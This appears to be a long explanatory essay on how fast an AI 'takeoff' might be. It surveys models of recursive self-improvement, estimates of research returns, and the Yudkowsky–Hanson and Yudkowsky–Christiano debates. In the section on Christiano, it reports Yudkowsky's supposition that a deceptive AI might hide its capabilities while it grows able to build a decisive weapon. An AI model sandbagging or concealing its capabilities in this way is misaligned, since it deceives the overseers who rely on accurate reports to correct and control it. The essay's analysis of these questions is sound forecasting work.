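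Robots can shorten each round of experiments. *Artificial Intelligence (AI), Synthetic Biology, and Robotics Combine to Improve Enzymes* (2026), from the US Department of Energy, describes a system at the University of Illinois that combines AI with a robotic laboratory to improve industrial enzymes. Adaptyv Bio, which tested Claude's proteins, argues that AI in biology will have to send designs to automated laboratories and learn from the results, because fixed datasets are not enough. The company has an interest in saying so, but AlphaFold's history supports the claim. For work on proteins, at least, such laboratories weaken titotal's argument that an AI would have to wait years for an automated laboratory. They would help little with the later stages, which would need equipment for handling single atoms in a vacuum.

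### The disputed enzyme discovery

The most publicised case is also the hardest to interpret. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, September 2026) announced a result from a biology group that Anthropic had formed that spring. About 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for unusual examples of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They found more than 200,000 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One copy found a string of repeated DNA sequences beside the gene for one of these enzymes, in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic says the analysis would have taken an expert weeks or months.

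Laboratory work has since added much less than the search did. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, Anthropic's team first examined experimental data that other scientists had published in 2022 and found that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* and saw small RNAs again. They have not shown whether the enzyme is active, whether it uses these RNAs, or what the system does. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that human scientists carry out all the group's experiments.

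Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his own unpublished research described "essentially the same finding", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He says that he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group used the same 2022 data to identify the RNAs more than a year before the announcement, according to a Russian-language report in The Insider. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis to Claude, and worries that Anthropic used them to train later versions. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists could not access them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that nobody has established that Mestre's work contributed to the result. Anthropic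 acknowledges that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme itself, and claims only to have recognised the wider system.

If Anthropic's account is right, Claude found something in existing data that most specialists had missed, much as humanity does with the senders' papers in Yudkowsky's story. If Mestre's drafts reached the model, the case is little evidence of independent discovery. Either way, the search took less than a day, and the system's function was still unknown at the time of the announcement. The case is good evidence that AI can speed up the search for promising leads, but it is not yet evidence that AI can find out what they do without experiments.

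AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in biology. Scripps News reports that OpenAI has announced a solution to a famous long-standing problem, although some mathematicians dispute the credit there too. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language that a computer checks automatically, so an AI can try an idea, find the mistake and try again without a laboratory experiment. We would expect this difference if titotal's argument is right. It is only moderate evidence, though, because AI companies have been working on mathematics for longer, and Anthropic's laboratory was only a few months old when it announced its result.

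### What would settle the question

Researchers could measure how the number of experiments a project needs changes as AI improves. They could, for example, give several generations of AI and a team of human experts the same design problem and the same robotic laboratory, then count how many rounds of experiments each took to reach a working result. The problem would have to lack a large archive of earlier results, since AlphaFold has already shown what AI can do with such an archive.

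CBN's experiments would allow a test closer to the disputed technology. Before the company tried its tools on a new surface, an AI could predict how often each operation would succeed and which mistakes would occur. If predictions for surfaces without data kept improving as models improved, that would be evidence that thinking can replace much of the laboratory work. If predictions improved only after new measurements, the pace of progress would still depend on the laboratory. In a harder test, an AI would design a small device with ten unfamiliar moving parts, and researchers would check whether the first one built works.

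## The case for a rapid takeoff

An AI that works on improving AI can test its ideas on computer chips, without growing bacteria or pumping down a vacuum chamber. This is why the case for a rapid takeoff now depends mostly on software. The case began as an argument about brains and evolution, and later writers turned it into an economic model in which progress speeds up or slows down depending on one number.

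### Reinvesting intelligence

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated this as an open question about returns on investment, asking whether an AI that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent gains enough to keep improving.

He illustrated the question with a nuclear reactor, where a neutron can split a uranium atom and release more neutrons. Each neutron leads to an average of *k* new ones, and the reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the first artificial reactor, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the other neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, the count would have doubled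 every tenth of a second.

An AI's growth would depend on how long each round of improvement takes as well as how much it gains. Yudkowsky compares an investment that grows a hundredfold in a year with one that grows by 0.1 percent an hour. If the gains are reinvested, the second grows more than 6,000-fold in a year. He therefore expected an AI to rewrite its software, or to buy or steal computing time, before turning to chip factories.

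Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more work, and millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually does more of the economy's thinking, and growth speeds up until world output doubles in a month to a year. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In an "intelligence explosion", a single AI improves itself so quickly that the rest of the economy hardly matters.

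Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion, mainly because of how human intelligence evolved. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it kept improving our ancestors' brains, and he saw no sign that each improvement took ten times as long as the one before. People then invented farming, science and computers, but could not use any of them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its inventions to improve its own intelligence. Evolution was an external process that applied roughly constant pressure to brains, whereas a self-improving AI would get better at improving itself with each gain.

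He also argued that small differences between minds can matter more than large differences in numbers. No quantity of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work. Nor, he thought, could evolution have made a human just by enlarging an earlier ancestor's brain fourfold, so much of the difference must come from better design. He concluded that better minds are worth more than bigger or faster ones, which are worth more than extra copies. Hanson's model counted only the extra copies. (Hanson replied that leaving something out of a model does not mean thinking it negligible.)

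These comparisons are good evidence that modest changes to a brain can have enormous effects, but weaker evidence about how hard an AI would find its next improvement. The fossil record shows roughly how long evolution took, and an AI's designers may already have found the easy improvements. Yudkowsky admitted that his model made only vague, qualitative predictions. He thought the period before superintelligence might last anywhere from seconds to years.

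He pictured an AI improving itself until it could predict protein structures, then using that ability to build molecular machines. AlphaFold has since predicted protein structures without improving itself, and no molecular machines have followed. A task that seemed to need something close to superintelligence turned out to need a specialised program and a large archive of data, though this doesn't refute the argument about reinvestment.

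Yudkowsky also predicted that a self-improving AI would either stall or improve explosively, with only a narrow range in between. He was writing about an AI improving itself without outside help. AI systems now do a lot of AI research without having set off an intelligence explosion, but they still have plenty of outside help, so this doesn't contradict his prediction.

### A model of the feedback loop

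Yudkowsky ended by asking for formal models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, provides a simple one. The model assumes that AI can already do every part of AI research and that the stock of chips stays fixed.

In one example, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, because the easy ideas have been used. Two AIs need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down.

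Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes three papers, or a month and a half, and the third takes about five weeks. Every later doubling is shorter still, and if nothing intervened, infinitely many would fit into eight months.

The general version uses the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *A* is efficiency and *R* is all the research done so far, then:

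A ∝ R^r

Doubling A therefore requires multiplying R by 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the chips now run twice as many AI researchers. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers shows how long each doubling takes compared with the last:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

If the first doubling takes a month, this gives:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Time for all doublings |
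|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years | No limit |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 4.8 months | 5.6 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |

Progress slows down at r = 0.7, is exponential at r = 1, and accelerates at r = 1.2, where all the doublings together take only about nine times as long as the first. This is hyperbolic growth, as in Bostrom's model, so the last column only shows how steeply the curve rises before physical limits slow it.

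Even with r below 1, software could improve rapidly in the first year. At r = 0.7, it would improve about thirtyfold in the first ten months. Forethought very roughly compares this to the current combined yearly gain from better software, better chips and higher spending, but the improvement would start from systems that could already do all of AI research.

The model leaves out a good deal by assuming that r stays constant, that twice as many AIs do twice as much research, and that they never run short of computing power for experiments. It also treats a smarter AI as equivalent to some number of extra AIs. Yudkowsky would presumably think this underestimates the effect of intelligence, since it implies that enough chimpanzees could replace a human.

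### What r might be

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research, because the same relationship should hold when people do it. They compare how fast software improves with how fast cumulative research grows. For example, if software efficiency doubled every 9 months while cumulative research doubled every 12.6 months, r would be 1.4.

The research group Epoch did this for several fields, using the number of researchers as its measure of effort for computer vision. Forethought lists its central estimates:

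| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning from trial and error with less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to computer vision, as the field closest to current AI. The estimate for that field has a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. If the first doubling took a month, a thousandfold improvement would take about two years at 0.8 and about three months at 2.4.

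Those times depend about as much on how fast progress is going when the loop closes as on r, which gets most of the attention. Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency now doubles about every six months. They think full automation might cut this to a month or two, because a company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. But the first AIs to match human experts might be very expensive to run. If an AI had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people. If efficiency were still doubling every six months when the loop closed, the same thousandfold improvement would take between a year and a half and twelve years.

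The model also does not estimate when the acceleration would stop. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a later paper, puts the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one at about 60 percent, and the chance of fitting in more than ten at about 20 percent. For these figures, the paper assumes that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before reaching its limits, which equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year. Davidson chose the range by interviewing people and asking others to review the result. In a comment on the paper, he called these estimates "especially speculative" and accepted that the true uncertainty was much greater, so the 60 percent is better read as his judgment than as a measurement.

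### From a model to a calendar

The Forethought model begins once AI can do all of AI research. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, also covers the period before that. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the scenario depends on extremely good coding agents (AI systems that write and run software on their own) becoming research agents that also understand experiments. Each generation then helps produce the next one sooner.

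Kokotajlo and his co-authors turned this into dates by estimating how long people would need to get from one level of AI to the next without AI's help, then dividing by how much the AI would speed them up. To illustrate with invented numbers, people might need 4 years to go from an AI that programs excellently to one that matches the best researchers, and another 16 to reach one far beyond them. If AI sped up research 5 times during the first stage and 25 times during the second, the stages would take about ten months and eight months, so 20 years of research would take less than a year and a half.

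Most of that compression comes from the second speed-up, which nobody can measure until the AI exists. If that speed-up were only fivefold, the second stage would take more than three years. The scenario is mainly useful for getting people who expect a slower takeoff to specify which stage would take longer and why.

In November 2026, Kokotajlo still expected superintelligence the following year. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports a discussion between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Even Erdil, whose median date for full automation was 2040, put it at about 20 percent.

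### The September 2026 paper

The most prominent recent statement of the case is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper is not an independent check on their model.

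Chan and colleagues conclude that a software intelligence explosion is possible, but they don't give a probability. They expect AI to do much more of AI research over the next few years and think people should take seriously the possibility that this research will be fully automated in that time. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that by the middle of 2028, AI will be able to complete research projects that take a person months.

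Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the automated workforce from the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that AI systems can produce. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, which Chan and colleagues widen to a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, which Eth and Davidson warned might not be true at first.

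The estimates for r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill and cover three areas of AI research. The central values are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 percent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

Chan and colleagues average the central values and calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation. They assume an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, close to the current one. If the first doubling took only a month, the tenfold speedup would take about four months.

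In their calculation, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last, whereas the formula above gives 82 percent for the same r. The difference comes from a second number, λ (lambda), which describes how progress changes when more researchers work at once. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. The calculation uses 1.40, so twice as many would make about 2.6 times as much. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's warning that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. With r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months at λ = 1, instead of 17, and nearly four years at λ = 0.5. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, but λ has a large effect on how soon anyone would notice.

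The schedule also conflicts with the length of training runs, which can take three months or more. The calculation allows less than three months for the third doubling and only about two weeks for the ninth. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that growth can't approach infinity unless the time for each trip around the loop shrinks towards zero. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could keep improving one model after its main training, or make training itself more efficient, but they don't know how much either would help.

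Chan and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Computing power grew rapidly during the years that supply the data, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from better hardware, which would make the estimates of r too high. Most estimates, however, ignore improvements made after the main training, which would make them too low. Chan and colleagues also have no data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate. They believe that AI's productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though those from newer systems are probably approaching it.

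Proponents of a rapid takeoff rely on a theoretical result to address tasks that resist automation. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors in which advances in one can aid others and economic growth pays for more research. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. In the model, tasks that only people can do don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Someone who expects lasting bottlenecks would dispute that it will.

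Chan and colleagues, citing Drexler, also list large-scale "atom-by-atom manufacturing" among the technologies that an intelligence explosion could bring forward by years or decades. But they say that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

### Whether AI research is like mathematics

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains that AI's progress in mathematics shortened his forecast for superintelligence. Early in 2026, he would have guessed it was most of a decade away. By November, he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 was plausible. In 2023, AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, it reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026, OpenAI announced its solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

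The usual reply is that AI has mostly solved problems people had already posed, and has shown little ability to ask deep questions or found new fields. Patel largely accepts this, but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so one good new concept is worth more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method trains a better model, so a machine that kept trying combinations of known ideas would be very useful to them. As an example, Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years earlier.

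He also thinks automated researchers would do far more work than human ones. In a passage that the economics blog Noahpinion quotes, he estimates that today's AIs work about 10 times as fast as people. Since they would also work nights and weekends, each would do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a human researcher. The arithmetic is about right, because a 168-hour week is 4.2 times as long as a 40-hour working week, and working 10 times as fast for that long gives 42 times the output.

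If AI let each researcher do fifty times as much work, progress would speed up by less than fifty times, because experiments that AI can't shorten would limit the gain, as they do in laboratories. The overall speed-up could still be dramatic.

Cindy Wu raised a more serious objection, arguing that Patel had skipped the hardest part. Before an AI can improve a score, someone has to find one that measures general intelligence and that the AI can't cheat. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that researchers already have several. They can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

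He adds that narrow improvements tend to spread to other tasks. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, but it also works well for generating images. They used school mathematics and simple programming to develop the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Much recent progress has come from better training data rather than better designs, but in a study that Patel funded, most of the improvement in public datasets came from better filtering and artificially generated text. Human machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in other fields, so he expects AI systems that do research to manage it too.

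These are good replies to the claim that nobody can measure AI progress, but AI research still differs from mathematics in a way that affects its speed. Checking a formal proof takes a computer little computation, but to find out whether a new training method produces a model that could discover general relativity, someone has to train the model. Small experiments can stand in for large ones if their results carry over, and researchers already extrapolate from small models to large ones with some success. Patel's analogy is therefore much stronger for improvements that show up in small tests than for those that appear only at full scale.

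## The case for a gradual or limited takeoff

People who reject the argument for a rapid takeoff disagree with different parts of it. Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano expect AI to transform the world, but over years and with much visible change along the way. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to help improve itself until friction slows its progress. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks nobody has given good reasons to expect an intelligence explosion. Someone can hold one of these views without the others. For example, Christiano expects world output to double within a year at some point, whereas Lambert expects progress to look closer to a straight line.

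### Hanson and the small innovations

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff in a series of posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose founders say they will keep their tools secret while the tools improve one another, then use them to dominate most of the world's industries. He asked whether a sensible investor would believe this. He compared UberTool to the work of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who tried in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Engelbart's inventions were widely adopted, but his laboratory gained no such dominance. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools left the most important part of the loop, the human brain, unchanged.

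AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports his general view that useful things improve "via lots of little things". He expects intelligence to resemble living organisms and industrial economies, which lack the simple core that academic subjects often have. If he is right, no single discovery would put one team far ahead, because each would add only a little and the team would still have to buy or copy thousands of others.

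Hanson therefore objects mainly to a *local* explosion. *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, on Overcoming Bias, describes a scenario in which a small team with negligible resources finds one big improvement to its AI's architecture, or basic design, and the improved AI quickly helps find several more. In a later comment on the same blog, Hanson traced the disagreement to Yudkowsky's belief that architecture matters enormously, when Hanson himself has never seen much evidence that it does.

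*What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) argues that a rapid takeoff is unlikely because it would combine three rare developments. The technology would have to advance in a very large jump, improve abilities across the board, and be both powerful and kept secret by a single project for a long time. If each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. But a commenter pointed out that the first two probably go together, since an AI that could improve itself would both advance quickly and get better at many things. The combination would then be much more likely than this calculation suggests.

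Hanson also reads the evolution of human intelligence differently from Yudkowsky. He says researchers who study human uniqueness attribute language and culture to several modest improvements in the brain, with no clear change of architecture. This is a weaker objection than it seems, because Yudkowsky could agree that the changes were modest and still argue that they had gigantic effects.

The AI industry has not closely followed what either Hanson or Yudkowsky expected. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be computer copies of human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. The transformer, a single design, improved performance on a wide range of tasks, which favours Yudkowsky's view. But no small team has left everyone else behind. Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, describes two or perhaps three companies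 pulling ahead together, helped by access to the best models and the resources to build the next ones.

Hanson's alternative is also fairly fast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his more recent view that the world economy will probably go through a transition lasting about a decade some time in the next few centuries. After that, it might double every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now. He differs from Yudkowsky mainly in expecting the whole economy to accelerate together, so that no single AI gets the chance to take control.

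### Christiano and the slightly worse AI

Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, with an argument that depends less on how innovation works. Before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, he argued, someone will build a slightly worse one that is still extremely useful, so it will already have changed the economy. Growth should therefore pass through, say, 50 percent a year before it reaches 100 percent, and Christiano expected the move from one to the other to take years rather than months.

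The argument for a gradual takeoff rests largely on economic incentives. Six months before a company trained an AI that could take over the world, half the money would presumably have been enough to train one that could earn a fortune, and it would be strange if no investor had taken the opportunity. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

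In a 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first but denied that its effects would be only slightly smaller. He pointed out that chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but no space programme, not even one a tenth the size of ours. He also couldn't think of a cryptocurrency that had most of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and a tenth of its transactions.

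Christiano responded to the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI companies try very hard to make their products useful, and the qualities designers aim for tend to improve smoothly. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point because evolution, whatever it was selecting for, produced a design in which a small addition led to a mind that could build nuclear reactors. He concluded that such designs exist and that AI developers could find them.

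Progress might also be smooth and still surprise almost everyone. If an AI's effective IQ started at 0.1 and tripled every year, it would reach 73 after six years, when perhaps a few specialists would have noticed, and 219 a year later. The growth rate in the seventh year would be the same as in every earlier year, but few people would have been tracking it.

Yudkowsky had two further reasons to expect little warning in the economic figures. First, regulators can delay self-driving cars for years after the cars work, but they can't delay an AI that never asks for permission. Second, a deceptive AI might hide what it can do. If its IQ were 200 and doubling every six months, and it needed an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon, it could pretend to be less capable than it was for the year it took to get there.

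Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view predicted ordinary life until the world suddenly began to end, and so made very few predictions that could be tested before then. He wanted Yudkowsky to name nearer events on which they disagreed. They found one in whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8 percent and Yudkowsky at 16 percent or more. An AI did reach that standard in time, which counts in Yudkowsky's favour, but only by a factor of about two, since both men thought it unlikely.

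Events since then have also supported part of Christiano's argument, that weaker AI would come before superintelligence and would matter. AI well short of superintelligence has already changed how programmers work and earned its makers a great deal of money. Its effects have not yet reached the scale he described, since world output is far from doubling in four years. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that weaker systems might exist for a few years without changing the outcome.

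### How fast the loop can turn

Christiano and Hanson can accept that AI can improve itself, but they say little about the mathematics of the process. Ord examines the mathematics and finds that many models wrongly treat improvement as continuous, like the cooling of an object. In practice, AI improves in steps, because someone has to design a new AI system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

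The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple model of an explosion in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Now apply the same schedule to generations of AI models, each twice as efficient as the last, but suppose that no generation can take less than three months:

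| Generation | Efficiency | Finished, with no minimum time | Finished, with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | Month 24 | Month 24 |
| 2 | 4 times | Month 36 | Month 36 |
| 3 | 8 times | Month 42 | Month 42 |
| 4 | 16 times | Month 45 | Month 45 |
| 5 | 32 times | Month 46.5 | Month 48 |
| 10 | About 1,000 times | Just before month 48 | Month 63 |
| 20 | About a million times | Just before month 48 | Month 93 |

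The two schedules are identical for almost four years. Then one rises towards infinity, while the other settles at four doublings a year, only twice Forethought's estimate of how fast software efficiency grows today.

Ord proves a more general result. If *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on are the generation times, growth reaches a vertical asymptote only if two conditions hold:

1. The sum *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite, so that infinitely many generations fit into a limited time.
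2. The improvements add up without limit.

The second condition is easy to meet, since adding the same small amount in each generation is enough. The first is very hard, because the generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly. If generation times have any minimum above zero, no asymptote is possible, however large the improvements are.

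A minimum time per step does not rule out a very rapid takeoff, because it limits the number of steps in a year but not the size of each step. For example, an AI might start with a capability of 1 on some scale, and each generation might add the square of its current capability. In a continuous version of this model that starts at the same rate, with three months as the unit of time, capability becomes infinite after three months. In steps of three months, capability stays finite, but it still goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806 by the end of the first year, and passes three million three months later.

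If each generation of AI takes at least about three months to produce, a company could produce at most about four a year. The speed of a takeoff would then depend on how much each generation improved on the last. If the gains were like those of recent years, a takeoff would take a long time. For AI to go from human level to far beyond it within a year, some generations would have to bring much larger gains than today's.

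Proponents of rapid takeoff can reply that not every loop involves training a new model. Ord agrees that the lengths vary enormously. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools can take seconds, while developing a successor to today's chip-making machines can take decades. He doubts that the quick loops would get far alone. An AI that kept rewriting its surrounding software would probably find some improvements and then run out, because the model itself would not change.

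He thinks a plausible explosion would have several phases. Progress would at first be exponential, at the rate human researchers achieve. As AI took over, generations would get shorter and growth would accelerate, until the generation time reached its minimum and growth became exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, growth would level off, perhaps well below the highest intelligence that physics allows, because it might reach the limits of neural networks, silicon chips or training data first.

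People at the time would find it hard to tell which phase the world was in. If some measure of AI grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued for a year, the measure would rise about 300-fold. It would not be heading for an asymptote, though many people would conclude from the first few months that it was. Ord shows that the returns over a limited period can't settle whether growth will reach an asymptote, because that depends on the returns at all higher levels too. Similarly, an estimate of r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but it only describes the range in which researchers measured it.

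Ord does not present any of this as reassuring. Even if AI made research only ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would arrive every year.

### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects much less than a runaway process. He says that would require AI to keep improving itself without outside help, each improvement to lead to a bigger one, and the process to lose no efficiency as it runs. He accepts that AI is becoming central to its own development, but he expects losses at every stage and calls the result "lossy self-improvement".

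The first loss arises because AI can only do narrow work alone. An AI agent can run experiments all night to lower a model's error on a test, but a lower error doesn't always make the model more useful to people. Lambert says over 90 percent of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without damaging something else. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which is a different skill from improving one number. Lambert remembers similar excitement about automated machine learning during his doctorate from 2017 to 2022, and says it never changed his job.

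Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher who goes from writing code by hand to directing three or four agents gains a great deal, but few people can keep 30 or 40 usefully busy, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Copies of the same model tend to produce the same ideas. Like laboratory time, steps that must happen in sequence limit how much extra agents can speed up a project.

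Finally, companies have to decide who gets computing time. Lambert thinks this will slow progress only slightly, but it makes him doubt that any company would give AI researchers billions of dollars' worth of chips to use without supervision.

In the discussion on Interconnects, one reader asked whether the friction is permanent or temporary. The whole argument depends on the answer. Many of Lambert's examples concern people supervising AI, and an AI good enough to do all of the research could presumably also think of the 300 tasks. Lambert expects the models to run into the same problem, but he gives less evidence for that than he does for people. Another reader suggested that companies could translate much of the research into tasks that are easy to check, which AI already does well.

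His record is also mixed. In a 2025 essay on Interconnects, he treated AI's failure to make discoveries as a reason to doubt that it would transform research, and this year's results in mathematics have weakened that point. The essay's point about test scores has held up better. AI companies pay for training data that closely resembles popular tests, so a score that rises sharply within 18 months mostly reflects what the company chose to work on. Such scores are poor evidence that AI is getting better at everything at the same speed.

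Lambert doesn't expect a takeoff, but his forecast of "lossy self-improvement" still allows for very capable AI. He thinks AI might soon be able to replace most remote workers, and he told one reader that we may already have AGI by his own definition.

### Where the training data would come from

When readers told Lambert that AI could produce its own training data, he answered that models are "quite awful" at this, though good at getting the most out of existing data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* develops the point into a separate argument for a slower takeoff.

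An AI can make its own training data when answers are easy to check. For example, it can write many mathematics problems, attempt them, and learn from the solutions that pass the check. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, similarly mastered chess in four hours by playing itself. Making such data is harder for tasks like running a company over several decades, because nobody can quickly check whether a plan was good.

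Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, thinks this will slow down even the automation of AI research. The work takes many skills, such as judging which experiments are worth running and managing dozens of projects at once, and much of the knowledge is in people's heads. He imagines every employee of the chip maker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their job aloud. Collecting enough data would take months, the first attempt to use it would fail, and someone would have to work out why. Enough such delays would lengthen a takeoff by several years.

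Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training exercises for AI developers, already sees a version of the problem. Expert attackers have to design his exercises on resisting malicious instructions, and the number he can hire is limited. He says that going faster just produces "slop".

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's model, replies that humans show a good learner needs little data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of the practice that the self-driving company Waymo gave its cars. If automated researchers discovered a learning method that efficient, AI could learn new fields quickly, with a small sample of real tasks to confirm that the method worked. He also notes that companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and he expects the market to "find a way".

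The comparison with the teenager is a little unfair, because a 17-year-old has spent 17 years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. But even that is far less experience than current AI needs, so Davidson is right that much better learning is possible. He can't show that automated researchers would discover it within months. Reed thinks they would be worst at finding new paradigms.

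Data is probably less of a problem for AI research than for most other work, because computers can check a lot of code automatically and the experts work for the company that wants their knowledge. The argument is therefore more convincing as a reason to expect a delay between superhuman AI research and superhuman law, management or manufacturing than as a reason to expect the research itself to stall. Transformer describes the two sides as differing mainly over timing, with one expecting the necessary breakthroughs within months of automation and the other expecting them to take perhaps five or twenty years.

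### Whether anyone has made the case

Thorstad thinks the claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people has so little support that its falsity should be uncontroversial, and that the disagreement should not be over timing. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI might come close to the human level, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow.

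He argues first that proponents bear the burden of proof. Very few things grow hyperbolically for long, so a claim that something will is improbable from the start and needs strong evidence. World population appeared to grow hyperbolically for part of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. It is about eight billion in 2026. Proponents who point to rapid progress in AI have to show that it will stay rapid while intelligence increases many times over, which is a much stronger claim than that progress is rapid now.

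Population growth is a slightly awkward example for Ord. He mentions a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, which found that population growth had sped up over the past million years, roughly in proportion to the number of people alive. This acceleration ended because richer people chose to have fewer children, so more output stopped leading to more people. AI companies, by contrast, have so far used their growing income to run more AI.

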